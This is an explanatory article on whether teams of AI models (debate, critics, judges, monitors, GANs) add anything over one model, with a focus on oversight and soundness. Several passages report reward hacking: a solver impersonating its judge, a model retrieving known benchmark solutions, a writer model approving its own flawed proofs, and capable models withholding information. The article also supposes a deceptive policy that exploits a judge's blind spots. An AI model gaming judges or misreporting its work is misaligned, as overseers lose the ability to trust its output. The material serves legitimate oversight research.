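# When several AI models together achieve what no single model can

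## What it means for several models to reduce to one

Many proposals for making AI safe use more than one model. One model produces an answer or takes an action, and others criticise, score, argue against or monitor it. Researchers hope these arrangements will let people oversee models whose work they can no longer check unaided, and developers already use some of them in training. The arrangements are more complex than a single model and need more computation. Whether they are worth using depends on what the additional models contribute that one model could not. It may also depend on whether the aim is better answers or protection against a misleading model.

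Suppose a strong model writes a mathematical proof that few people could check. A second model, the attacker, looks for a step that fails. A weaker model, the judge, then reads both the proof and the attack and decides whether to accept the proof. The writer is the policy, the model whose output the others oversee. If the writer instead drafted the proof, searched it for errors and approved it alone, something could be lost. The attacker may have had information the writer lacked, or training may have rewarded the attacker for exposing errors and the writer for hiding them. Training on the judge's verdicts may also have improved the writer's proofs, in which case the loss would appear only in the next round of training.

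### Training, reward and judging

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a model's weights are the strengths of the connections between those units. One trained set of weights is one model, even if it is run twice with different instructions to fill two roles. In gradient-based training, a program measures how far the model's output falls short on an example, calculates for each weight whether a small increase would widen or narrow the shortfall, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that narrows it. A second model can therefore influence the first only through the numbers that enter this calculation or through text that the first model reads.

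Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of example answers. The model produces several answers, each gets a numerical score called the reward, and the update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. For arithmetic or code, a program can compute the reward from an answer key or tests.

Proofs in ordinary language and long reports have no answer key, so developers often let another language model judge them. It reads the question and the answer, sometimes with written criteria, and its verdict becomes the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score for an answer y to a question x as a sum:

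score(x, y) = true quality(x, y) + bias(y) + noise

The bias term covers whatever the judge wrongly favours, such as length or flattery. Unlike noise, bias does not average out over many examples, and training raises the score by increasing whichever term is easier to increase.

Reward hacking is a rise in the score that comes from a flaw in the measure, such as a judge's mistake, instead of from better work. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) recalls an early case in which a simulated boat circled to collect bonus points and never finished its race. In June 2026, the software company Cursor had an auditing model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark. The auditing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

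Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a setup close to the proof example by training a solver on competition mathematics under a weaker judge whose weights stayed fixed. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution, and the solver's reward r was the share of eight judge votes in its favour. Reward rose while accuracy fell, as the solver learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. Well before the end of training, it did so almost every time. In the other version, a critic wrote a short attack before the judge voted and received 1 − r, so it gained exactly what the solver lost. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a solver trained on the answer key. Without a word limit, however, the critic won almost every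 round by writing at length, which the judge favoured. The judge also ruled on final answers, so the result does not carry over directly to proofs.

A judge can also do damage without being exploited. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with another model's verdict as the reward. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, that one model answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model was tested on questions that were not in the training set, and it refused to answer for 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of them, so the eleven rejections had changed whether it answered but left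 its knowledge nearly intact.

Engineers paired networks long before language models could evaluate each other's outputs. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces images or other data, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real examples, which provides a signal for improving the generator. In an actor-critic method, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. In self-play, a model trains against copies of itself, as many game-playing programs do. A generator can also be paired with a verifier, which checks the generator's proposed answers, and checking an answer is often easier than proposing one. Similarly, a policy can be paired with a monitor, another model that flags suspicious behaviour. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), for example, uses a monitor that scores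 outputs from 0 to 10 for signs of reward hacking, and applies a threshold to the scores.

### Three meanings of reduction

The statement that several models reduce to one can be a claim about computation, about weights or about resources.

In terms of computation, several models working together always reduce to one. A writer, an attacker and a judge together form a single program that takes in a problem and outputs a verdict, because a program that calls three others is still a program. But the attacker is still part of that program, and the reduction doesn't show whether removing it would change the verdict. Similarly, the fact that a court with two advocates is one procedure is no reason to remove the defence.

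The more substantive claim, about weights, is that one trained model can play every role. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) gives a formal version for workflows whose members all run on the same underlying model. At each step, the workflow selects a role, gives the model that role's instructions and the history so far, and samples the next message. A single conversation that switches instructions at the same points samples from the same probability distribution at every step, so by induction the full transcripts also have the same distribution. The proof requires that tools respond predictably, that both runs use the same rule for sampling text, and that the choice of next role depends only on the visible history and the tools' outputs. In tests on coding, mathematics, question answering and planning, one agent matched the workflows' performance at lower cost, because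 it did not have to reprocess the shared text for each role.

If one set of weights can fill every role without loss, the benefit of an arrangement cannot come from knowledge or skill that only a different model has. It must come from something else, perhaps the rewards, what each role can see, or the additional computation. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, the solver and the critic shared one set of weights, but neither could see the other's reasoning, so a single conversation that showed everything would have been a different game. The critic's training also mattered. In preliminary runs with an outside critic whose weights stayed fixed, the arrangement did no better than the baseline.

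The proposition about workflows concerns models that have finished training, but a model may be able to play a role only because another model was used to train it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that when they asked their proof writer to produce and assess a proof in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws. They had trained that verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They then used it to train the writer, so the experts' scores reached the writer through another model. About a quarter of the weight in the writer's reward was on honest and accurate self-assessment. The final model used one set of weights to write and check its own proofs. It solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for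 undergraduates.

The claim about resources is the one that matters when deciding whether an arrangement is worth building. Several models reduce to one in this sense if a single model with the same evidence, computing budget and training signal does at least as well. In the proof example, the lone writer may read everything that the attacker and the judge read, use as much computation for checking as they would have used, and learn from any labels or verdicts used to train them. Leaving out any of these allowances biases the comparison in the team's favor.

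In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that require joining several facts, giving both the same number of reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words). Across three families of models, they found that uncounted computation and the handling of long inputs explained many of the advantages that others had credited to teamwork. They also argue from information theory that a single agent that uses all the evidence perfectly does at least as well as a team. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a team with two to three times the computation of a single agent only matched its success rate of 0.739.

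Some evidence points the other way. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that, on a broad test of academic knowledge, debate scored 1.3 percentage points higher and a layered mixture of agents 2.7 points higher than one model that used a similar amount of compute to sample many answers and keep the most common one. These gains are small, and sampling with a vote is only one way for a single model to use its compute. A mixture can also draw on models that know different things, in which case it and the single model are not working from the same information.

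Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, trace much of the disagreement to what each side holds fixed. Results that favour one agent usually rest on the assumption that it works as well with a long text as with a short one, which is often untrue of real models. On a long bookkeeping task, Anchan and Sen measured how accuracy fell as material piled up and how much was lost at each handover. From those figures they correctly predicted that a chain of fresh agents would outperform a single agent on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 entries. Yet every agent in the chain ran on the same model, and the task required a fresh start rather than a second model. Their analysis would count a single agent that wrote itself a summary and cleared its memory as the same system.

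### Average quality and worst-case acceptance

These comparisons count right answers on ordinary questions. Safety often depends instead on how likely an arrangement is to accept a false or harmful output when the policy may be trying to mislead it. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts two of every hundred flawed proofs, and both confidently cite a lemma that does not exist. A policy that has discovered this weakness can cite such a lemma in every flawed proof, and the judge will accept nearly all of them, even though its measured error rate on ordinary proofs is still 2%.

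Complexity theory has a standard way to state the stricter requirement. A prover, which may be powerful and may lie, tries to convince a limited verifier of a claim x. The soundness error is at most ε if, for every false x,

Pr[the verifier accepts x] ≤ ε, whatever strategy the prover uses.

The completeness error is the chance that the verifier rejects an honest proof of a true claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference organiser who must decide whether a model's schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and the organiser checks one at random against fixed records, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/J, whatever argument the model gives for it. The guarantee can be far stronger for claims with enough mathematical structure. A set of tests in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified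 Framework* (2026) has soundness errors below 2⁻²³, roughly one in eight million. A language model judge has no such bound, because its error rate describes only the examples it was tested on.

A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), which separates the two explicitly, a model may get many problems wrong and still be unable to pass off a wrong answer as right. A stricter check can also reject more sound proofs. The verification system in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if all eight passes of a verifier accept it. If each pass independently had an even chance of missing a certain flaw, all eight would miss it once in 256 times. But if each pass wrongly rejected a sound proof 5% of the time, about a third of sound proofs would fail. The calculation for flawed proofs also assumes that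 the passes are independent, which eight runs of the same weights may not be.

How much weight to put on the worst case depends on how likely the policy is to mislead. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that a model can know things its supervisor does not without causing harm, so long as its reports are truthful and its aims match the supervisor's. *Friend or Foe* (2025) considers a designer who lets an AI decide which patients to treat without knowing whether its aims are good. In one case, the AI can secure treatment for at most a share q of the patients. An aligned AI picks patients who need the treatment and a misaligned one picks patients who do not, so q limits the benefit and the harm equally. A designer who worries more about misalignment should set q lower.

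The same divide appears in the experiments on training. Yue and Vance found that their models did well on average without a judge. Rewarding a model for the answer that most of its own earlier samples agreed on, and for abstaining where they disagreed, came within 0.2 points out of 100 of training with the answer key. For short factual questions, this is a reduction to one model, and it uses less training signal than the rule allows. However, it assumes that the samples are honest attempts. The proof writer of Shao and colleagues depends on the same assumption when it accepts a proof that has passed 64 of its own checks, because a deceptive model could write a false proof and approve it 64 times.

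## Why one reader of all the evidence can match a team, and when it cannot

A message between agents cannot contain more information about the answer than the material its writer had, so a single model that reads all of that material has at least as much information as a team. This information-theoretic argument is sound, but it applies to an ideal reader, and real models differ from that reader in ways that affect both accuracy and safety.

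### Messages cannot add information

Tran and Kiela state the argument with three quantities: Y is the correct answer, C is the full context (the question, the documents and any working so far), and M is everything the team's members write to one another. The members compute M from C, perhaps with some random choices, so M is connected to Y only through C.

Mutual information, written I(Y;C), measures how much C reduces uncertainty about Y on average. If four answers are equally likely and C settles which is right, I(Y;C) is 2 bits. A message that rules out two of the four carries 1 bit. By a standard theorem called the data processing inequality, no way of processing C can yield more information about Y than C already holds:

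I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

Bits are not correct answers, so a further step has to connect the inequality to error rates. Suppose the team has some rule for turning its messages into a final answer. A lone reader of C can write out the messages that the team would have written, making the same random choices with the same probabilities, and then apply the team's rule to them. Its answers follow the same distribution as the team's, so it is wrong equally often. If C also holds something useful that the messages left out, the reader may be able to do better. Writing P(error | X) for the lowest error rate that any rule can reach from evidence X,

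P(error | C) ≤ P(error | M)

In the example with four answers, the best rule based on the message is right half the time, and the best rule based on C is always right.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, extend the result to decisions in which some mistakes are worse than others. They treat a team as a network whose members each apply a decision rule to what they see and pass messages on, until one of them acts. They compare the network with a central Bayesian decision maker, who works out how probable each state of the world is given all the evidence and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. If no member of the network receives a new signal from outside, the central decision maker does at least as well as the network. However elaborate the network is, it assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to each possible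 body of evidence. The central decision maker picks the best action for that evidence, and a lottery can do no better than the best action in it.

The theorem also quantifies the loss from delegation. Suppose the team assigns a probability to each outcome, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Deciding from the messages M instead of the full record H then adds an expected loss of I(Y;H|M), the information the record provides about Y once the messages are known. This added loss is never negative, and it is zero if the messages keep everything relevant.

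Ao and colleagues illustrated this loss with 200 multiple-choice questions from a broad academic test. GPT-4.1-mini, working alone, answered 90.7% correctly. In a relay of three agents, the first analysed the question without answering it, the second reasoned about the choices from that analysis, and the third picked a letter from the second agent's notes. Accuracy fell to 43.5% with three agents and to 22.5% with five, below the 25% expected from guessing. On a subset of 50 questions, passing on four probabilities instead of prose raised the three-agent relay's accuracy from 58.1% to 75.2%. The loss in this experiment was unusually severe because the later agents never saw the original question, which most real teams would show to everyone.

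### What the theorems assume

Both theorems compare a team with the best possible reader of the evidence. A real model can match that reader only if it makes full use of its context at any length, has all the evidence the team obtains, has enough computing power to do whatever the team would have done, and shares the overseer's goal.

The assumption that one model has all the evidence can easily fail, but it is usually easy to fix by giving the model what it lacks. Ao and colleagues wrote questions about 200 fictional entities, which GPT-4.1-mini could not have met in training. It answered 24.3% correctly without help and 82.7% with a tool for looking the entities up. On the academic questions, it already knew most of what it needed, and access to Wikipedia did not improve its score of 90.7%. Because a single agent could use the lookup tool, new evidence is a reason to add a tool or a document.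 It justifies adding another model only if nobody can give the evidence to the first one.

The theorems also leave out the resources needed to gather evidence. In an October 2026 revision of their paper, Ao and colleagues study a coordinator that receives short reports and uses resources whenever it consults the records behind them. Suppose two providers are each free in only one of 100 time slots, numbered 00 to 99, and an appointment needs both at once. A different specialist sees each provider's calendar and may report one digit of the free slot's number. If both report the tens digit and the digits match, ten slots remain possible and the coordinator may need ten checks. If one reports the tens digit and the other the units digit, only one slot could suit both, and two checks are enough to confirm whether it does. Either digit is equally informative about its own calendar, but its usefulness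 to the coordinator depends on which digit the other specialist reports. A central reader with unrestricted access to both calendars would need neither report.

The revised paper divides the coordinator's risk of error into V(H), the lowest risk that the information H allows, and e(H), the additional risk from using that information badly. A reviewer that rereads the same reports can reduce only e(H), since reducing V(H) requires looking at the records again. A second model with no new evidence can therefore still help, provided the first one misused the evidence it had.

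Computing power matters because mutual information does not measure the computation needed to work something out. The product of two large primes determines both primes, so a message giving one of them adds no information in the technical sense, but a reader who cannot factor the product still learns a great deal from the message. A team gains no advantage from this over a single model with the same total computing budget, since that model could factor the product itself. A weak judge who can check a factor but not find one may benefit greatly.

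The assumption about goals matters most for safety. P(error | C) is the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that a model will use that rule. A decision maker with a different loss function will use the same evidence to choose the action that minimizes its own expected loss, and better evidence will help it do so.

A second model can help an overseer even when it has no evidence that the first model lacks. Suppose 30% of a writer model's proofs contain a flaw, and its context is enough to identify all of the flawed ones. If the writer aims to have every proof accepted, it will label them all valid. Because its verdict never varies, the verdict has zero mutual information with the truth, and an overseer who relies on it accepts every flawed proof. Now add an attacker that has less information than the writer and finds only half of the flaws,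 but points to each one in a way that the overseer can check. The overseer can then reject those proofs, so accepted proofs with a flaw fall from 30% of all submissions to 15%.

If the overseer is the single reader in the reduction, and reads all the evidence and uses it perfectly, the attacker adds nothing. But people need help with oversight because they cannot do this, and a model that can may have the wrong aims. The theorems therefore limit how much a team can improve the quality of answers, but leave open whether it can add safety. Tran and Kiela list safety constraints as outside the scope of their study.

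Models may not pursue a shared goal even when told to. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, researchers instructed groups of models to maximise the group's revenue in a setting where a model lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible collective result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To separate a lack of skill from a failure to cooperate, the researchers automated one side of the communication. They found that several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing improved these models' results. The finding weakens the case for teams as well as for lone readers, because a second model protects the overseer only if it reports what it notices. Training may have to give it an incentive to do so.

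### Comparisons with equal budgets

On quality, Tran and Kiela's own experiment agrees fairly well with the theory. They tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions from FRAMES and the four-step part of MuSiQue. The members of a team together had the same token limit as the single agent.

The teams had five designs. In the sequential design, a planner divided the question into steps, and a chain of workers solved them in order. In the subtask design, workers solved separate parts in parallel. The roles design gave the whole question to two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. In the debate design, two agents answered and then criticised each other. In the ensemble design, several agents answered independently and a judge chose among their answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and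 two sets of questions.

| Token limit | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

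The single agent has the highest average at every token limit except 100, which is too few tokens for useful reasoning under any design. Most of the teams' lead at that limit came from the Gemini models, whose reasoning tokens Tran and Kiela could count only approximately. At the highest limits, the single agent leads several designs by less than a point, and for some models its lead disappears. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, debate answered 47.0% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, against 41.9% for the single agent. Prompting the single agent to consider ambiguities and rival interpretations before answering closed most of that gap, raising its score to 45.5%.

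The token limits were maximums, and the systems used different amounts within them. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 260 reasoning tokens per question as a single agent and about 530 as a sequential team. The single agent still solved more questions. Of 1,175 questions, it solved 124 that the team missed, and the team solved 72 that the single agent missed. On those 72, the team had explored about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, and the right answer appeared far more often in the team's reasoning. On the 124, the team had tended to drift away from the question. The ideal reader in the theorem would have solved both groups, so the single agent fell some way short of it.

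*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) reports a broader comparison. It covers 260 configurations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks that require an agent to act over several steps, such as searching the web or fixing software. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: independent agents, agents under a coordinator, agents that exchanged messages as peers, and a hybrid of the last two. All configurations had the same tools, prompts and limit on total iterations.

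The effect of using a team varied widely by task in the preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). On financial analysis, a coordinated team averaged 63.1% success, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. On a planning benchmark set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, and agents working independently averaged 17.0%, compared with the single agent's 56.8%. In one Minecraft task, the single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In the coordinated team, one agent researched the recipe, a second checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting.

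The financial gain does not contradict the theorems. The agents gathered their own evidence from the web and from company filings, and several agents searching in parallel covered sources that one agent working in sequence with the same tools did not reach. The teams may also have done more work. The study's measure of coordination overhead was 58% to 515% higher for the teams than for the single agent, so equal limits on iterations probably did not mean equal work.

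Across the six benchmarks, the single agent's success rate was the best predictor of whether a team would help. In the preprint, adding agents tended to hurt performance once the single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The published paper reports that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of configurations on two benchmarks held back for validation, SWE-bench Verified for software repair and Terminal-Bench for command-line work. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle, and it has exceptions. On a benchmark of office tasks, the single agent averaged 62.9%, but the team of peers reached 66.4%. Their fitted statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance, though it picked the best design in 87% of held-out configurations. Coding seems to follow the general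 pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

### Where real models fall short of the ideal reader

A team can beat a single reader on the same evidence if the reader uses that evidence badly. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the text given to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random words, the single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team, but at 70% the team was clearly better. Masking tokens led to a similar reversal, but deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences on the same subject did not. The team's advantage thus appeared when misleading or damaged text made the useful parts hard to pick out. An ideal reader of the same corrupted text would still have matched the team, so the reversal came from how the model processed the text, not from any extra information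 available to the team.

*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) separates information from processing more directly. It studied groups of agents that each saw part of a situation and had to agree on a decision. It compared them with a single agent that received all the observations, merged without error. GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini did unexpectedly badly as the single agent, even though it had all the information. When several agents received the merged observations and deliberated, these two models did significantly better than when one agent decided alone with the same information. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. In Ao and colleagues' terms, deliberation reduced e(H), and the weaker models had more of it to reduce. A single agent given as long to reflect might have done as well.

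Separate contexts can help for another reason: they spare each agent from reading everything. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, express the trade-off as an inequality. One worker finishes its part of a task with a long context M and sends the next worker a short message m. (M now stands for the context and not for the messages.) The next worker has its own instructions X and must work out a target Y. Shortening M to m removes H(M|m) bits, the uncertainty about M that remains for someone who has read only m. It also loses an amount Δ of information about the target:

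Δ = I(M;Y|X) − I(m;Y|X)

To weigh the two, Yu and colleagues use the information bottleneck, an established method that assigns each message a cost of I(M;m) − β·I(m;Y|X). The cost rises with everything the message retains and falls with the relevant part, and β sets how much the relevant part counts. A single agent that keeps its full context corresponds to m = M, with a cost of H(M) − β·I(M;Y|X). Subtracting the cost of a short message from this leaves H(M|m) − βΔ. Separate contexts therefore come out ahead when

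H(M|m) > βΔ

Yu and colleagues assume that β is small for weak models, which get confused by long contexts, and large for strong models, which can find what they need in a long text. Under this assumption, the same summary can help a weak model and harm a strong one.

One study compared a team with a single agent that followed the same list of subtasks and could see everything. It made 18 such comparisons, using five benchmarks and three models. In a text simulation of household chores, one worker only had to tell the next where an object was. The team beat the single agent by 19.4 percentage points with Qwen2.5-7B, 15.7 with GPT-4o-mini and 2.3 with the much stronger Qwen3.5-27B. With the strongest model, the team did slightly worse than an ordinary single agent that had no list of subtasks, scoring 89.5% against 90.3%. Another task was to plan a trip under strict overall constraints, where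 late choices depended on many earlier details. There the team beat the single agent with the list by 1.7 and 16.1 points with the two weaker models, but lost to it by 23.3 points with the strongest.

The inequality explains the direction of these results better than their size. Yu and colleagues infer β from a model's general ability instead of measuring it, and H(M|m) counts every discarded bit as a benefit, even bits that would have done no harm. A β that rises with ability also suggests that the gain should shrink steadily from the weakest model to the strongest, but on the travel tasks the middle model gained most. The weakest model solved almost none of those tasks in any arrangement, so it may have had little chance to improve.

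### Attention costs and handoff costs

Anchan and Sen use quantities that an experimenter can measure. They assume that a task has L steps, that steps fail independently, and that the task succeeds only if every step does. For each step they calculate −ln(probability of success), which can be added across steps. A long context raises this value, and they call the increase the attention tax. Starting from a summary instead of the full record also raises it, and they call that increase the handoff tax.

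In the paper's running example, an agent checks a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary for a fresh agent takes 300. The assumed cost is 0.002 + 0.000005c for a step with c tokens in context, and 0.02 for each handoff. These numbers are illustrative.

At step t, the single agent is reading 1,000 + 400t tokens, so the step costs 0.007 + 0.002t. A fresh agent that handles one transaction reads the instructions, a summary and that transaction, 1,700 tokens in all. Its step costs 0.0105, or 0.0305 with the handoff. The single agent's step first costs more than this at the twelfth transaction, when it reaches 0.031. By then, however, the chain of fresh agents has paid for eleven handoffs, most of them poor value. Over a ledger of L transactions, the single agent's total cost minus the chain's is

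(L − 1)(0.001L − 0.0215)

This is positive only if L is greater than 21.5, so the chain first outperforms the single agent on a ledger of 22 transactions. At that length, the single agent's total is 0.660, which gives a success rate of 51.7%, and the chain's total is 0.6495, which gives 52.2%.

Handing over after every transaction is wasteful, though. In this model, the best number of steps per agent on a long ledger is about √(2 × handoff tax ÷ increase in cost per step), which here is √(0.04 ÷ 0.002), or about 4.5. With five transactions per agent, under the same assumptions, the chain is ahead from the eighth transaction onwards. The table shows the chance of completing the whole ledger correctly.

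| Transactions | Single agent | One transaction per agent | Five transactions per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

If a longer context did not make a step more likely to fail, handoffs would only make results worse and the single agent would win at any length, as the theorems imply. Whether real models fail more often as the context grows depends partly on what counts as failure. Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The share of wrong numbers hardly changed, from 5.5% with no added text to 6.0% with the most. But the share of responses that left out the answer line required by the instructions at the top rose from zero to 25.5%.

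Errors rose much faster with context length on actual ledgers, where each step depended on earlier ones. The same model got 2.7% of steps wrong with fewer than 2,000 tokens of context and 71% with more than 36,000. To measure the handoff tax, Anchan and Sen ran the same five transactions twice, once as a continuation of the conversation and once from a note. They estimated the tax at 0.036 for notes of up to about 300 tokens, but the margin of error was wide and included zero. They used these measurements to calculate how often a single agent and a chain of agents doing five steps each would succeed. They left percentage fees out of the calculation because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong too.

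For ledgers of 20 transactions, Anchan and Sen predicted success rates of 46% for the single agent and 61% for the chain, and observed 50% and 69%. At 50 transactions, they predicted 1% and 27% and observed 6% and 24%. At 100, they predicted 0% and 7% and observed 0% and 11%. They predicted that the chain would overtake the single agent at 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. The shortest ledgers tested had 20, so the runs did not locate this crossover. Anchan and Sen settled on their method of analysis only after all the runs were complete.

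On ledgers with 20 transactions, the chain produced about twice as many tokens as the single agent, largely because of its notes. On ledgers with 100 transactions, both systems produced about 10,000 tokens per ledger, but the single agent processed two million input tokens compared with the chain's 200,000, because it reread its growing context at every step. The chain got the final balance exactly right on 10 of the 100 ledgers of this length, and the single agent got none right.

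## A second network as a source of training signal: GANs and actor-critic methods

A second network can matter even if nobody uses it after training, as with the verifier that Shao and colleagues used to train their proof writer. In a generative adversarial network (GAN) or an actor-critic method, engineers train two networks together, then usually discard one. The mathematics of both designs shows what the discarded network contributed, and researchers have since found ways to do without it in both.

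### The ideal GAN game is one objective for one model

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN. Its generator G turns random numbers z into an image G(z), and its discriminator D outputs D(x), the estimated probability that an image x is real. Both networks train on the same quantity, where the first average is over real images and the second over generated ones:

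V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Training adjusts D to raise V and adjusts G to lower it. The gradient for G passes back through D, so it shows how to change each pixel so that D rates the image as more likely to be real.

Let p(x) be the probability of an image among the real ones and q(x) its probability among the generated ones. For a fixed generator, each x contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to V. The derivative of this with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when

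D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Suppose the real images are handwritten digits, half of them 3s and half 8s, and the generator draws 3s 90% of the time. If its digits are otherwise perfect, D* is 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, for a 3 and 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, for an 8. The generator can therefore lower V by drawing more 8s.

Substituting D* into V shows what the generator minimises when the discriminator is perfect. Let m be the average of the two distributions, (p + q)/2. Then D* = p/2m and 1 − D* = q/2m, and moving the two factors of ½ outside the averages gives

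V(D*, G) = KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m) − log 4 = 2 JSD(p, q) − log 4

KL(p‖m), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/m) over images drawn from p. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, is the mean of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m). It is zero only if p and q are identical, and it never exceeds log 2. In the digit example it is about 0.10, and it falls to zero when the generator draws as many 8s as 3s.

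With a perfect discriminator, then, the contest between the two networks reduces to minimising a fixed function of the generator's output. Anyone who could calculate that function could train the generator without a discriminator. But the calculation requires p, which is known only through examples, and q, which a GAN's generator can sample from but cannot compute. The discriminator estimates the ratio p/q from samples, since D*/(1 − D*) equals p/q. It learns about real images only from the training set.

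### How GAN training fails

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training converges if both networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator. But in their experiments, they updated the discriminator once for each generator update. An imperfect discriminator gives a lower V than D* would, so the generator minimises a lower bound on the divergence. As *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) points out, minimising a lower bound guarantees nothing about the divergence itself. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains that when a limited discriminator finds little difference between real and generated images, the generated images may be realistic or the discriminator may be too weak to detect their flaws.

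A discriminator that is too good causes a different problem. Suppose every real example is the number 0 and every generated one is the number t. The divergence is log 2 for any t other than zero, so reducing t from 10 to 0.1 doesn't lower it. Some later GANs instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, it is the distance between t and 0. Goodfellow and colleagues used a simpler remedy for early training, when the discriminator easily rejects everything the generator produces. They trained the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead of lowering log(1 − D(G(z))). When D is 0.001, this makes the slope with respect to D about a thousand times steeper.

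The two networks can also keep reacting to each other's updates without converging. Zhao illustrates this with a game in which one player chooses x to lower the product xy and the other chooses y to raise it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η², so the players spiral outwards. With η = 0.1, they are 64% further from the equilibrium after 100 steps than when they started.

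In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few kinds of image. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that this could happen if the generator trained for too long against an outdated discriminator. In the example with digits, a discriminator that still rates 8s highly would push the generator towards drawing only 8s.

*UCD* (Xia, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of how close a GAN comes to equilibrium. The test applies to GANs that generate images of a requested class and whose discriminators see both the image and a class label. Near equilibrium, such a discriminator should rate a real photograph of a dog higher with the label "dog" than with the label "car". Xia and colleagues tested a leading GAN on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its discriminator ranked the correct label among its top three only about 10% of the time, and among its top ten about 20%.

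Training the discriminator to classify images, instead of giving it the label, improved this score. This is weak evidence of a better equilibrium because the new training directly targets what the test measures, but the images also improved.

### Folding the discriminator into the generator

Some generators can calculate the probability that they would produce a given image. Autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece, can do this exactly, while diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many small steps, can do it approximately. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to train such models without a separate discriminator.

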